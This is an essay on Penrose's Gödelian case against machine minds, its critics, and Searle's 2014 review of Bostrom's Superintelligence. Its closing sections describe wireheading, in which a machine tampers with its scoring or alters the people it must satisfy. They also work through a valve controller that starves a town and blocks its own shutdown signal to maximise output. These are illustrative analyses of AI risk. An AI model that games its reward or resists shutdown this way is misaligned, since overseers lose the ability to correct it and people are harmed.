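It can be very hard to know whether a system is consistent. Koellner's example is Peano arithmetic with the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture connected with prime numbers, added as an axiom. This system is consistent if and only if the hypothesis is true. In 2018 the hypothesis was still unproved, so nobody knew whether the system was consistent. Penrose could reply that an idealised mathematician would eventually find out. But someone who could find out whether any given system is consistent could also determine whether any given computation runs for ever. No computer can do that, so an argument that starts by crediting people with this ability assumes its conclusion.

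### The critics of 1995

The journal *Psyche* published nine commentaries on *Shadows of the Mind*, and Penrose answered them together in January 1996. Several critics chose one of the two ways to avoid his conclusion.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott thought that human mathematicians are obviously not sound. McDermott (1995), in *[STAR] Penrose is Wrong*, cites Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map. The proof contained a mistake that no one pointed out in print for eleven years. McDermott accepted Penrose's conclusion that mathematicians don't use a knowably sound algorithm, but called it harmless to AI. The conclusion doesn't rule out a program that is as good as a human mathematician and just as fallible.

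Penrose had tried to block this by setting aside slips and considering only what mathematicians regard as "unassailable". McDermott asked what "unassailable" could mean in practice. Publication in a good journal doesn't guarantee truth, and some errors have survived in print for more than a century.

McDermott also argued that Penrose confused two kinds of formal system. A computer follows exact rules for moving from one internal state to the next, but what it prints need not follow from any consistent set of axioms. He could write a program that responds to any statement P by printing "P and not-P". The hardware would be working perfectly, and the program could still give sensible answers about whether the earth is flat. So even if someone proved that a certain program was running in McDermott's head, he would have no reason to think its conclusions were always right.

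Penrose replied that individual errors don't matter, because mathematicians can correct them. He argued that there is an ideal standard of proof, and that people can usually tell, with enough time, whether an argument meets it. He asked how mathematicians could strive for an ideal that is beyond computation if they were only computers. He added that if mathematical reasoning were fundamentally unsound, most of science would collapse.

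This last point is too strong. Engineers trust the mathematics they use to build bridges without being infallibly certain of all the mathematics anyone could ever do. Programs can correct errors too. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, had worked on programs that draw provisional conclusions and withdraw them when new information arrives. In *Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs*, McCarthy (1995) complains that much of Penrose's own reasoning is provisional in this way, for instance when he prefers the simplest explanation of something, but that Penrose never lets the computer reason like this. Penrose also reasons about formal systems in general, and McCarthy saw no reason why a program couldn't do that too.

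McCarthy sketched how a robot might be aware of itself. One region of its memory, which he called its consciousness, would hold the sentences it was currently reasoning with, including sentences about its own beliefs, goals and intentions. This bears on Penrose's argument, which is about what a computer can do, because the robot would at least be able to examine its own beliefs and how it had arrived at them. Searle would say that this is more symbol manipulation and involves no experience.

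Self-correction doesn't entirely remove Gödel's limits. Lucas had already said that a fallible machine would remain subject to them as long as it corrected its mistakes. *Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems* (2022) develops a version of Gödel's disjunction for this kind of setting. Anyone who holds that human intelligence is computable then has to accept an absolute limit on human reason, which may be disappointing but is hardly absurd.

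In *Minds, Machines, And Mathematics* (1995), the philosopher David Chalmers granted that our reasoning may be sound once we discount slips. He denied only that we could establish this by examining the program behind it. Penrose had argued that we could, since we would recognise each axiom as true and each rule as valid. Chalmers replied that a program simulating a whole brain would be an enormous process that takes in a statement and eventually outputs "yes" or "no", without recognisable axioms and rules. Logicians can always convert such a process into an equivalent set of axioms and rules, but the rules may be as complicated as the original program, so nobody could check them by inspection.

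We couldn't discover the program by introspection either. Neuroscientists might discover it by studying brains, but they would be using evidence from outside the system, and a system can without contradiction learn from such evidence something it couldn't prove unaided.

Hans Moravec's *Roger Penrose's Gravitonic Brains* (1995) makes a similar point through comedy, by continuing a dialogue from Penrose's book. In the original, a robot mathematician goes mad when confronted with its own Gödel sentence, and its maker shuts it down. In Moravec's continuation, the robot revives and points out that Penrose has never seen the Gödel sentence he claims to understand, because the program it comes from is too long to read in a lifetime. It then offers him a sentence of his own, "Penrose must err to believe this sentence." The robot can see that the sentence is true, but Penrose can't believe it without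 making a mistake.

Penrose called this a travesty, because the sentence resembles the paradoxical "This sentence is false" more than anything in Gödel's work. He has a point, since Gödel's sentence is a precise claim about whole numbers and Moravec's is not. But Moravec's example does show that it may mean little when one thinker can't consistently accept a sentence that another can see is true.

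### Could the program be unknowable?

Penrose admitted in 1996 that the mind might run on a sound program whose soundness people can't recognise. He found the idea far-fetched and asked where such a program could have come from. It would have to deal correctly with mathematics beyond the usual axioms of set theory, an ability our remote ancestors didn't need for survival. He thought natural selection had instead favoured a general ability to understand, which people later applied to mathematics.

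The evolutionary account of how people came to be good at mathematics is sensible, but it doesn't establish whether the general ability is computational. Evolution could have produced a general-purpose learning program for the same reasons. Penrose rules this out only by relying on the Gödel argument, so the evolutionary account doesn't independently support that argument.

Penrose gave a different answer about machines. AI researchers don't need to understand every connection in a robot's brain, but they know the procedures that produce it, such as training a neural network. He argued that one could in principle use those procedures to construct a formal system covering everything the robot would ever assert as unassailable. The robot could study that system too, and would then face its own Gödel sentence.

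But knowing how a program came about doesn't reveal whether it is sound. An engineer may know every detail of how a neural network learned and still be unable to guarantee its answers. Penrose therefore needs the robot to be certain, for some other reason, that its considered assertions are never wrong. To deal with occasional errors caused by chance events, he proposed considering all possible versions of the robot and its surroundings together, so that correct assertions would outnumber the rare mistakes. McDermott replied that a mathematician's surroundings include other mathematicians, and perhaps a childhood teacher, so the calculation would soon have to simulate whole universes. Nobody could then be confident that the result was a sound method of proof.

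Later work by logicians has identified the gap in the argument precisely. Koellner uses a formal theory of what an idealised mathematician can prove, with assumptions very favourable to Lucas and Penrose. For example, this mathematician knows every truth of elementary logic, including those with more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe. William Reinhardt showed that even under these assumptions, it is consistent to suppose that the mathematician's output matches that of some machine. Timothy Carlson later proved that the mathematician can even know that such a machine exists, but not which machine it is.

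Similarly, someone can know that one of the tickets in a lottery will win without knowing which one. Koellner suspects that Lucas and Penrose overlooked this distinction. They could prove that no mathematician can identify a particular machine as equivalent to human reason, and they concluded that no such machine exists.

### The new argument

*Shadows of the Mind* also contains what logicians call Penrose's new argument, which doesn't require anyone to inspect and certify a program. Chalmers thought most readers had missed it because Penrose had put it at the back of a long chapter.

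Let F be a formal system, and let "I am F" mean that F captures every method of proof open to human mathematicians. A mathematician who comes across F can reason like this. If I am F, then F is sound, because human methods of proof are sound. Let F′ be F with the statement "I am F" added. If I am F, the added statement is true, so F′ is sound as well. The Gödel sentence of F′ is therefore true, and F′ can't prove it. But I have just worked out that it is true, using only my own methods and the assumption that I am F. Those are exactly the resources of F′, so F′ should be able to prove it. This is a contradiction, so I am not F. The same reasoning applies to every other formal system.

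Chalmers found no obvious flaw in this argument and called it much more worthy of attention than the earlier versions. On reflection, he decided the problem was the assumption that we know our own reasoning is sound. Adapting a result of the logician Martin Löb, he showed that this assumption leads to a contradiction even without any assumption about computers. A woman who is certain that she never believes anything false could consider the sentence G, "I do not believe G". She can see that believing G would make her wrong. Since she is certain she is never wrong, she concludes that she doesn't believe G. But that conclusion is G itself, so she now believes G, which makes G false.

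Chalmers argued that claiming to know with complete certainty that our reasoning is sound leads to a contradiction, whether or not our brains are computers. He inferred that Penrose had rejected the wrong assumption. In his view, we should give up the claim to certainty, which leaves us no reason to give up the idea that we are computers, and our reasoning may still in fact be sound.

Penrose replied that people can trust their own methods without contradiction if they limit that trust to statements that a particular computation never halts. A mind that was always right about such statements could believe in its own reliability, because in general G is not a statement of that kind.

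This reply is good but limited. If the believer is a computer, "this program never outputs G" is a statement that a computation never halts, so the contradiction comes back. Penrose can therefore say that computation makes a difference. His opponents can still deny that mathematicians are infallibly certain of everything their methods might ever lead them to say about halting. They can also point out that, as Penrose accepts, similar reasoning excludes *oracle machines* (imaginary devices that Turing equipped with correct answers to the halting question) and many more powerful devices. Human understanding would have to exceed all of them. Penrose embraced this result and called understanding "something very mysterious". It seems at least as likely that the premise about self-knowledge is too strong.

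Penrose said in 1996 that he would welcome a professional logician's view of this reasoning, and several logicians have since examined it. The argument runs into difficulty because it applies the ideas of truth and provability to statements that are themselves about truth and provability, which is where paradoxes such as "This sentence is false" arise. Shapiro, in *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument*, finds that the premises appear to be inconsistent without restrictions on these ideas, while the usual restrictions either invalidate the reasoning or require further assumptions. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, set up a theory called DTK that allows such statements but avoids the paradoxes. Gödel's either-or is provable in DTK. *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019), a survey, reports that Penrose's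 new argument fails in DTK but still describes it as the most promising argument of its kind.

*Penrose New Argument and Paradox* reports that no consistent theory can express Penrose's argument in a straightforward way, but it describes a reasonable theory of truth in which his overall strategy yields a valid proof that the mind is not a machine. The proof depends on a pathological feature of that theory, so it is unlikely to convince anyone who isn't already persuaded. This work shows that Gödel's theorem leaves open whether the mind is a machine, as Gödel thought in 1951.

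### Four positions on minds and computers

Penrose sorted views about minds and computers into four positions. In slightly simplified form:

- A: All thinking is computation, and carrying out the right computation is enough to produce awareness.
- B: Awareness comes from the brain's physical action. A computer can simulate that action, but the simulation doesn't produce awareness.
- C: Awareness comes from the right kind of physical action, and no computer can even properly simulate that action.
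- D: Awareness can't be explained in physical, computational or any other scientific terms.

Position A is strong AI. Searle holds position B and Penrose holds C. Searle accepts that computers can simulate mental processes, while Penrose denies even this. Searle (1995) describes the difference in the same way in *The Mystery of Consciousness*, a review of several books including *Shadows of the Mind*.

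Penrose (1990), summarising his first book, called Searle's Chinese room "quite persuasive" against simple programs but not conclusive against very complicated ones. He thought position B tenable but complained that it does nothing to explain why brains should produce awareness and computers running the same steps should not.

Only position C implies a limit on what computers can do. Under A, computers face no limit that people do not. Under B, a computer lacks awareness but can produce the same outward behaviour as a brain, including that of the cleverest strategist who ever lived. D concerns the separate question of whether science can explain awareness, and Chalmers noted that a person could accept both C and D. If C is true, brains do something that no computer can reproduce, and the difference should show in behaviour. Penrose wrote that without genuine understanding a computer would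 usually "be found out" by sufficiently sensitive questioning.

In another of the *Psyche* commentaries, *Between The Motion And The Act*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin (1995) doubted that the gap would show in behavior. Penrose took the objection to be that everything a person ever says or does amounts to a finite output, and some program can produce any finite output. He replied that such a program would need stored answers to every possible line of questioning, and the number of these grows exponentially. If an interrogator chooses between two questions a hundred times in a row, there are about 10<sup>30</sup> different conversations. Whoever wrote down the correct answers would also need to understand the questions. This is a fair reply to a giant answer book, but it doesn't apply to a program that works out its answers as it goes along.

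C alone doesn't establish how capable machines can become. The halting argument concerns a very unusual task, in which a system must establish a truth constructed from its own program. It doesn't imply that designing a drug or winning a negotiation requires the same ability. Penrose connects them by treating understanding as a single quality that depends on consciousness and that people use in mathematics and everywhere else. McDermott wondered how this applies to five-year-old children, who are conscious but can't follow Gödel's theorem. Penrose could answer that they have the same quality in a less developed form. But he would still have to show that machines can't achieve the everyday results of understanding by some other means, which the theorem doesn't establish.

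### Quantum collapse in the brain

Position C requires something in nature to be *non-computable*, meaning that no step-by-step procedure could reproduce it on a computer, however fast. Penrose looked for it in quantum physics. In quantum theory, a particle can be in a *superposition* of several states at once, but a measurement finds it in only one of them. Physicists disagree about how this happens. Penrose proposed that it is a real physical event connected with gravity, in which an unstable superposition soon collapses into one of its alternatives. He suggested that the selection of that alternative might be non-computable. With the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff, he proposed that the process takes place in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside the brain's neurons. A single event could involve thousands of neurons and subtly alter the strength of many connections between them at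 once. The theory is called Orch OR, short for orchestrated objective reduction.

Penrose and Hameroff's theory that consciousness depends on quantum events in microtubules remains a minority view. Stanley Klein, one of the *Psyche* commentators, questioned whether superpositions could last long enough in microtubules or spread from one neuron to another, and Penrose agreed that this was a fundamental problem. When Rick Grush and Patricia Churchland attacked the theory, Penrose and Hameroff accused them of misleading arguments and factual errors. The dispute was still active in 2014, when Penrose and Hameroff published *Reply to seven commentaries on "Consciousness in the universe"* after reviewing their theory in a physics journal. Penrose said in 1996 that the non-computable physics he needed had "yet to be discovered", and it still has not been. Chalmers also objected that if it is mysterious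 why computation should produce experience, it is just as mysterious why quantum events in microtubules should.

Penrose's Gödel argument against computers doesn't depend on microtubules, so the failure of Orch OR would not affect it. Orch OR depends more on the Gödel argument, because without it there is much less reason to look for non-computable physics in the brain. Even if Penrose is right about the physics, the limit he describes applies only to computers in today's sense of the word. He wrote in 1990 that a properly intelligent artificial device would have to be conscious and to use the same non-computable processes as the brain. He said nobody knew how to build one, even in principle, but he didn't claim that it was impossible.

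## Searle's 2014 review of Superintelligence

Searle reviewed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in "What Your Computer Can't Know", an essay in The New York Review of Books of 9 October 2014, fifteen years after he reviewed Kurzweil. Like Kurzweil's book, *Superintelligence* is about machines that outdo people, but it warns that they might kill everyone. The essay also reviewed *The 4th Revolution*, in which Luciano Floridi, another Oxford philosopher, describes how information technology changes the way people see themselves.

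Bostrom's book is about machines that nobody has built, and Floridi's is about people who already spend much of their lives online. Searle thought that both books neglected consciousness. He believed that there would be no information or computation without it, and he used this claim to reject Floridi's picture of reality and to reassure people who feared the machines Bostrom describes.

### Adding two and two

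Searle notes that "computer" once meant a person who did calculations. He argues that when he adds 2 and 2, he is computing regardless of what anyone else thinks. When his pocket calculator does the same sum, its circuits pass through a series of electrical states that count as addition only because a conscious being can interpret them that way. *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence* (2017), a blog post, quotes his conclusion that what happens in the calculator has "no psychological reality at all".

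Searle had made this claim about observer-relativity in 1990, but the 2014 wording includes a qualification. He writes that the electrical changes are computations relative to "some actual or possible consciousness" that can interpret them. The word "possible" covers the case of a laptop that keeps running after everyone leaves the office, since somebody could still come back and read the screen. It also weakens the claim, because whether somebody *could* interpret a device as adding depends on how its parts work, which is a physical fact about the device.

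Searle does not mean that computation is a matter of opinion. He relies on a distinction between two senses of "subjective" from his 1995 book *The Construction of Social Reality*. A judgement such as "Mount Everest is more beautiful than Mount Whitney" is subjective because its truth depends on people's attitudes. A backache is subjective because it exists only if somebody feels it, but it can be a plain fact that a person has one. Institutions depend on people's attitudes to exist, and there are plain facts about them too. *What A Computer Can't Know, Its Owner Does* (2014), a software engineer's response to the review, quotes Searle's example that The New York Review of Books objectively exists.

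Searle holds that a desire, like a backache, exists only if a conscious being has it. On this view, an engineer might say that a machine "wants" to win and use that description to predict its moves accurately, even though the machine has no desires.

### The argument against Bostrom

The part of the review that deals with danger is short. In outline, Searle argues as follows:

1. What a computer does is computation only relative to conscious beings who can interpret it. Running a program therefore gives the machine no beliefs or desires of its own.
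2. People who worry about a malicious superintelligence are right to worry only if its malicious motivation is real.
3. Motivation can't be real without consciousness, and computers aren't conscious.
4. So there is no real danger of superintelligent computers "rising up and killing us, all by themselves".

MIRI quotes his statement that such machines have, "literally speaking, no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". Searle is using "intelligence" in the psychological sense he had defined against Kurzweil, in which only something with a mental life is intelligent, so he can say without contradiction that a superintelligent computer has no intelligence. Engineers call a drone autonomous if it flies without a pilot, but Searle reserves the word for beings with purposes of their own, so he isn't predicting that machines will always need an operator.

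Searle concludes that "the machinery has no beliefs, desires, and motivations". As with his thirst example, the claim about programs doesn't establish this, because something else about the hardware might produce desires. Searle says that engineers design computers to behave as if they had a psychology, and that no psychological reality corresponds to the behaviour. This is very plausible for a laptop, but it is harder to be sure about machines that engineers might build decades later by methods nobody has yet thought of.

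The most important step in Searle's argument is his statement about malice, which answers his own question about why appropriate behaviour isn't enough. *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* (Hibbard, 2014) reproduces the answer. Searle says that behaviour is enough for many purposes, but not if people are worried about "a maliciously motivated superintelligence". He adds: "Without consciousness, there is no possibility of its being real." Because Searle describes the worry as one about malice, showing that a machine is incapable of malice would resolve it. He would need a further argument to reassure someone who fears what the machine will do, whatever its state of mind.

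Selmer Bringsjord tried to refute Searle's review, and Pietarinen tried to refute Bringsjord in *What your computer still can't know*. Pietarinen argues that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can't compute information of any consequence unless somebody observes its output.

### Deep Blue and Kasparov

Searle's main example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in a 1997 match. He complains that people routinely describe this as the same kind of event as Kasparov's victories over the previous champion, Anatoly Karpov. Searle argues that to play and win, Kasparov has to be conscious that he is playing chess. He must also be conscious of countless details, such as his opening move with the king's pawn and the knight threatening his queen. Deep Blue is conscious of none of this. Searle concludes that nobody can "literally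 play chess", or do much else that is cognitive, without consciousness.

He had used chess in a similar way in 1999, when he adapted the Chinese room to answer Kurzweil. In the Chess Room, the symbols represent positions on a board, and a man who doesn't know the game wins by following the rule book. The people outside wrongly conclude that he understands chess.

*Jon Searle I Married a Computer* (2002), another blog post, asks whether a child playing a first game with the rule book open is also not really playing. Searle could answer that the child knows it is a game and is trying to win. That seems right, but then the objection to the man in the room can't simply be that he looks things up.

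Searle uses the Deep Blue example to argue that "play" and "win" apply literally only to conscious beings, not that Deep Blue was weak at chess. In "The Chess Master and the Computer" (*The New York Review of Books*, 2010), Kasparov wrote that he had been champion during the years when computers "challenged, then surpassed, human chess players".

When a knight threatens his queen, Kasparov consciously sees the threat and uses what he sees to choose a move. Deep Blue also had to detect such threats to avoid losing its queen, and it did so by working through possible continuations and scoring the resulting positions. In Ned Block's terms, the information about the knight was available to guide the program's actions, even if the program had no experience of it. Searle uses the example to argue that a computer can win at chess without a mind, and his critics accept this description of the match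 but use it against him.

### What Searle concedes

Searle makes two concessions that are larger than his tone suggests. He says that if a computer can fly aeroplanes, drive cars and win at chess, "who cares if it is totally nonconscious?" Mistakes in flying and driving can kill people, so he accepts that a machine without a mind can do dangerous work, and that its behaviour is what matters to anyone who relies on it.

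Searle also readily grants that a conscious programmer could send out robots "to kill every recognizable human in sight", a passage that Häggström quotes in full in *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?* All the malice would be the programmer's. By contrast, Searle calls it unrealistic to think that computers would intentionally set out on their own to destroy us. Levine's sympathetic summary, *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, compares the remaining danger to the misuse of fire or nuclear reactions.

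Searle thus accepts that machines without minds could kill everyone they meet, but denies that they could do so from motives of their own. Bostrom's standard examples fit neither of the cases Searle describes. Someone who programs a machine to make paperclips is conscious but doesn't want to kill anybody, and Bostrom doesn't suppose that the machine is malicious.

Near the end of the review, Searle asks how engineers would build an artificial brain. He returns to his comparison with the artificial heart, which, unlike a computer model of a heart, pumps blood, and does so without muscle tissue. He thinks an artificial brain might also work in quite different materials, because nobody knows how much of the brain's chemistry is essential. He adds that, as far as he knows, nobody in AI has ever taken the project seriously.

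Searle's reassurance applies only to computers that lack whatever in brains causes consciousness. If engineers did make a conscious artificial brain, its motives, including any malice, could be real by his own standard, and he has no argument that such a machine would be safe.

In this discussion of how to make an artificial brain, Searle writes that what matters are "the inner mental processes, not the external behavior". That is sensible if the aim is to produce consciousness, because lifelike behaviour doesn't prove success. Hibbard quotes the line as a mistake about the danger of AI, which Searle isn't discussing here.

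Ned O'Gorman, a communication scholar, questions the comparison with hearts in The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2014). An artificial heart pumps, but it may not skip a beat in terror or grow stronger with exercise. It duplicates a real heart only in the respect that keeps the patient alive. Searle likewise picks out one thing brains do, causing consciousness. Brains also plan and control movement, and a machine might duplicate those abilities without consciousness. Searle's own remarks about flying and driving allow for this.

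### The book and Searle's summary of it

Searle writes that Bostrom warns of an "impending apocalypse". In Searle's summary, Bostrom argues that we will soon have computers as intelligent as ourselves, followed by vastly more intelligent ones that are "quite likely to rise up and destroy us all". Parts of this summary are fair, but "soon" misstates Bostrom's view.

In the preface to *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom writes that it is "no part of the argument in this book" that a big breakthrough is near, though he thought it somewhat likely that machines would surpass human general intelligence this century. In the first chapter he mocks confident forecasts. He observes that since the 1940s people have often expected intelligent machines in about twenty years, and that the expected date has receded by a year every year. Twenty years is close enough to attract attention and far enough away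 to allow for several breakthroughs, and the forecaster may have left the job by then.

Bostrom was also more cautious than the experts he cited, giving more weight to later dates. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, a guide to the chapter, gives the median answers from a set of surveys of AI researchers as a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2022, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. Bostrom wrote that even a 10% chance of human-level AI not arriving by 2100 seemed too low.

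Searle may have been thinking of what Bostrom expected to happen after machines reached the human level. Bostrom thought superintelligence might follow quickly, and he compared progress in AI to a train that is likely to "swoosh right by" Humanville Station. The experts surveyed in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) expected superintelligence less than 30 years after human-level AI, and they put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome for humanity at about one in three.

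Searle's summary fits Kurzweil's predictions better than Bostrom's. Bostrom says his book is not about exponential growth, and he avoids the word "singularity" because of its utopian associations. The error doesn't damage Searle's argument, since a machine without motives would lack them whenever it was built. But if superintelligence didn't arrive within a few years, someone who knew the book only from the review might dismiss it as a failed prediction.

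Searle's phrase "quite likely to ... destroy us all" reflects Bostrom's view more accurately. Bostrom argues that catastrophe is the likely default outcome, and says people will probably get only one chance to prevent it. He also thinks they might succeed, and he spends several chapters on how to control a superintelligence or give it suitable goals.

The phrase "rise up" suggests a revolt by resentful slaves. Bostrom doesn't describe one, though some of his images encourage that reading. The book opens with a fable about sparrows who decide to raise an owl before they have learned to tame one, and the preface compares humanity's future position to that of gorillas, whose fate now depends on people. Owls and people are conscious animals with desires, so a reader who remembers these comparisons better than the definitions could easily imagine a machine with an animal's motives. Bostrom anticipated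 something like this misreading and asked readers not to mistake each new idea for "the most similar-sounding cliché" they knew.

Searle's most serious omission concerns consciousness. Bostrom says his definition of superintelligence is "noncommittal regarding qualia", the felt qualities of experience. In a note to the passage, he also makes no assumption about whether a superintelligent machine could have "true intentionality". He remarks in passing that it could, contrary to Searle, but that this seems irrelevant to the book's concerns. MIRI pointed out in February 2015 that Searle mentions neither passage. An earlier definition by Bostrom, quoted in Magnus Vinding's *Reflections on Intelligence* (2016), also leaves open whether a superintelligence would be conscious.

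In that note, Bostrom says that a machine could have real intentionality, which Searle had denied of computer programs since 1980. He also says that the danger is the same whether or not it does. To show that machines are safe because they lack minds, a reviewer would have to answer this second claim. Bostrom argues for neither claim in the note, and Searle was entitled to reject them, but his review did not tell readers that Bostrom had considered the objection and thought it irrelevant.

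Bostrom does treat consciousness as morally important elsewhere in the book. He worries about "mind crime", in which a superintelligence runs simulations so detailed that the simulated people are conscious, and then mistreats or deletes them. He also imagines a rich future economy in which efficient but unconscious programs have replaced every being capable of enjoying it. In both cases, consciousness affects how bad the outcome would be, but neither implies that a machine must be conscious to cause it.

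### Floridi's letter and Searle's answer

Floridi's book is about a change in how people see themselves. Copernicus showed that we are not at the centre of the universe, Darwin that we are not at the centre of the animal kingdom, and Freud that we are not fully rational. Floridi adds that Turing removed us from the centre of the world of information. We now share what Floridi calls the *infosphere* with machines that also process information.

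Searle objected that nothing in physics intrinsically contains information. He thought the idea of a universe made of information was not well defined, because most of that information depends on observers. He also wrote that Floridi "sees himself as the successor to Copernicus, Darwin, and Freud".

Floridi called the review "astonishingly shallow and misguided" in a reply that his publisher posted as *Luciano Floridi responds to NYROB review of The Fourth Revolution*. He said he had credited the fourth revolution to Turing, not himself, and had never claimed that the world in itself is made of information, only that people now understand it in terms of information.

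Floridi agreed with Searle that computers can't think or know anything. Floridi had in mind ordinary devices that outperform people at more and more tasks "despite being no cleverer than a toaster". He argued that these devices succeed largely because people have rebuilt the surroundings to suit them. He worried about what these surroundings allow mindless machines to do.

The New York Review of Books printed the letter with an answer from Searle, who concentrated on information and didn't address the point about toasters. He said that information exists either in conscious thought or in things such as books, computers and temperature gauges, where it depends on conscious minds. He concluded that Floridi's thesis was false if Floridi meant that the world is made of information, and trivial if he meant only that our ways of conceiving the world are informational, because conceiving of something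 always involves information. He added that he had found nothing in Turing's work even remotely like Floridi's views.

Searle is right that Floridi's more modest claim has rather little content, but he is unfair about the bolder one. He quotes Floridi as suggesting that "what is real is informational and what is informational is real". In the fuller passage, which Searle also prints, Floridi says this holds once we interpret reality in terms of information. Searle then drops that condition and asks whether Floridi now wants to deny his own words.

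Floridi's letter also contains an objection that bears on Searle's case against Bostrom. Floridi says that many facts are *relational*, meaning they depend on two things together. Whether something is food, for example, depends on the substance and the animal that eats it, but not on what anyone thinks, since sand is never food. Floridi thinks the information in a train timetable also depends on the right kind of message and the right kind of receiver. If computation is also relational, it can depend on something outside the computer and still be an objective fact. Searle's published answer doesn't discuss the example.

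### Why Floridi also rejected the fear of extinction

Floridi didn't take his point about toasters as support for Bostrom, though it might seem to be, because it separates performance from thought. In *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L*, published in spring 2015, he attacked both camps. "Singularitarians" expect a dangerous superintelligence in the foreseeable future. "AItheists", among whom he named Searle, are so irritated by this that they insist computers can never think and conclude that there is nothing to discuss.

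Floridi called any apocalyptic vision of AI "just silly". He thought the real danger was that people would misuse digital technology, and that talk of superintelligence distracted the rich from poverty, war and environmental disaster. He and Searle agreed on this more than their exchange suggests. The Norwegian newspaper Ny Tid featured both men in its report on a conference about technology and the human future, where Searle said that he sometimes lectures to Google employees and tells them they are talking nonsense.

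Floridi called true AI "utterly implausible" because we understand very little about our own intelligence and have no idea how to begin engineering it, but he did not argue that superintelligence is impossible. He also mocked arguments from exponential trends. The Economist had joked that turkeys, which had more than doubled in weight since 1929, would be as big as people in 150 years. As Floridi says, growth often levels off, so a steep curve alone proves little. But Bostrom had said his case didn't depend on extending such curves.

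Floridi's main reason is also hard to reconcile with his own account of technology. He says that a phone now plays better chess than a master and that a computer can land an aircraft with no understanding. He compares the difference between machines and people to that between a dishwasher and a person washing dishes. If machines can beat people at one task after another without understanding anything, engineers may not need to understand human intelligence before they build something that outperforms it. Floridi's best reply is that these machines depend on an environment arranged for them, as a dishwasher depends on its plumbing. How much this would limit machines is an engineering question, and the answer doesn't depend on whether they think.

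Unlike Searle, Floridi accepts that if some kind of superintelligence were to appear, "we would be in deep trouble". But he thinks this is no more worth worrying about than the arrival of the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse, which would be worse. Searle was willing to suppose that computers would one day surpass people at almost anything, but he still held that they would not turn on us by themselves.

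## Whether a dangerous machine needs a mind, debated since 2014

Searle's review depends on the assumption that a machine without a mind is not dangerous. Most who replied accepted for the sake of argument that computers have no minds, but asked why that would make them safe.

### Measuring intelligence by behaviour

David Chalmers had addressed a similar objection four years earlier in *The Singularity* (2010), which examined the argument that machines cleverer than people would design machines cleverer still. He expected Searle and Ned Block to object that a machine could duplicate everything people do and still lack consciousness, understanding and intentionality. Unlike them, Chalmers thinks that a machine that copied a brain's internal computational structure, as well as its outputs, would have a mind. But he set that dispute aside and, for his argument, measured intelligence wholly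 by behaviour, meaning the physical outputs that a system produces or is disposed to produce. He wrote that machines with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were truly intelligent.

Defining intelligence by results is less evasive than it looks, because Searle had already accepted that a computer can be more intelligent than a person in that sense, and Chalmers uses the word in much the same way. But the definition leaves open whether anyone will manage to build such a machine and what the machine would do with its abilities. Searle's remarks about motives concern the second question.

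In a comment on the review dated 20 September 2014, Bill Hibbard wrote that the danger of AI "is in its behavior", and that malicious motivation is irrelevant to many of the ways a superintelligent machine could do harm. Google had put great effort into making its self-driving cars safe, and he expected far greater dangers from computers that ran the world economy and kept everyone company. He was particularly worried about *wireheading*, in which a machine gets a good score by tampering with the scoring. It might falsify its own observations, or it might alter the people whose approval it is supposed to earn, for example by making them easier to satisfy.

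MIRI replied with a thought experiment in which a player is trapped on a giant chessboard, where Deep Blue steers a robotic knight that can crush people. The player would care which outcomes the program tends to produce and how good it is at producing them, not whether it "literally" plays chess, which Searle denies. Rieck similarly argues in *Consciousness Is Overrated Anyway (for AI)* that being stamped on by a boot hurts whether or not the wearer is conscious.

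These comparisons show that a machine without a mind can be dangerous, which Searle never denied. His critics also need to explain how a machine could do great harm that nobody intended. On this point, MIRI says Bostrom's argument assumes that faulty code can have consequences in the real world, that engineers can write something like Deep Blue for the physical world in general, and that a mismatch between what the programmers meant and what they wrote wouldn't necessarily cripple the machine.

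The first is obviously true, and the argument from missing ability disputes the second. The third is easy to overlook. Many programming errors are harmless because the program stops working. But an error in a planning program's objective leaves the planning intact, so the program will search through its options as well as ever and pick the wrong one.

### Ten units of water

Stuart Russell worries about errors of this kind. In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), a reply to other contributors on the website Edge, he compared giving a machine a badly specified objective to the stories of the genie in the lamp and of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

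Suppose a factory and a town share ten units of water a day. A program sets the valves to maximise the factory's output. The factory makes three tonnes of goods per unit of water, so an even split yields 15 tonnes, and giving the factory nine units yields 27. The best solution for the program's objective is to give the factory all ten units, which yields 30 tonnes and leaves the town with no water.

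Giving the town some weight in the objective may not help. If each unit that reaches the town adds two points, the score is 3*f* + 2(10 − *f*), or 20 + *f*, which is still highest when *f* is 10 and the town gets nothing. If each of the town's units were worth four points, the program would give it everything and close the factory. To get a sensible split, the designers need something else, such as a rule that the town always receives at least four units.

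That is easy to add here because anyone can see the town. It is much harder when a program controls thousands of things and the designers have to think of each one in advance. Russell says only that such programs will *often* push the neglected variables to extremes, not always. For example, if the factory can't use more than seven units, every split that gives it at least seven has the same score, and the town's share depends on how the program breaks ties.

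In everyday language, the controller wants more output, believes that the factory could use the town's water, and decides to take it. Searle would say that none of this is literally true. Without using "wants" or "believes", we can instead say that the program calculates a score for each of eleven settings, from zero to ten units for the factory, selects the setting with the highest score, and sends the matching signals to the valves. Under either description, the scores and valve movements are the same and the town has no water.

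Self-preservation can be explained the same way. Suppose an engineer plans to shut the program down at noon and give the afternoon's water to the town, which would cut the day's output from 30 tonnes to 15. Suppose the program can predict this and can block the shutdown signal. Blocking the signal scores 30 and allowing it scores 15, so the program blocks it, and it doesn't have to fear being switched off to do so.

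Both suppositions are important, because an ordinary valve controller can neither predict what an engineer will do nor stop the engineer from restoring the town's water by the afternoon. The example refutes the idea that harm requires a motive in Searle's sense. It doesn't show that the harm would be catastrophic, which depends on how much the machine can predict and control.

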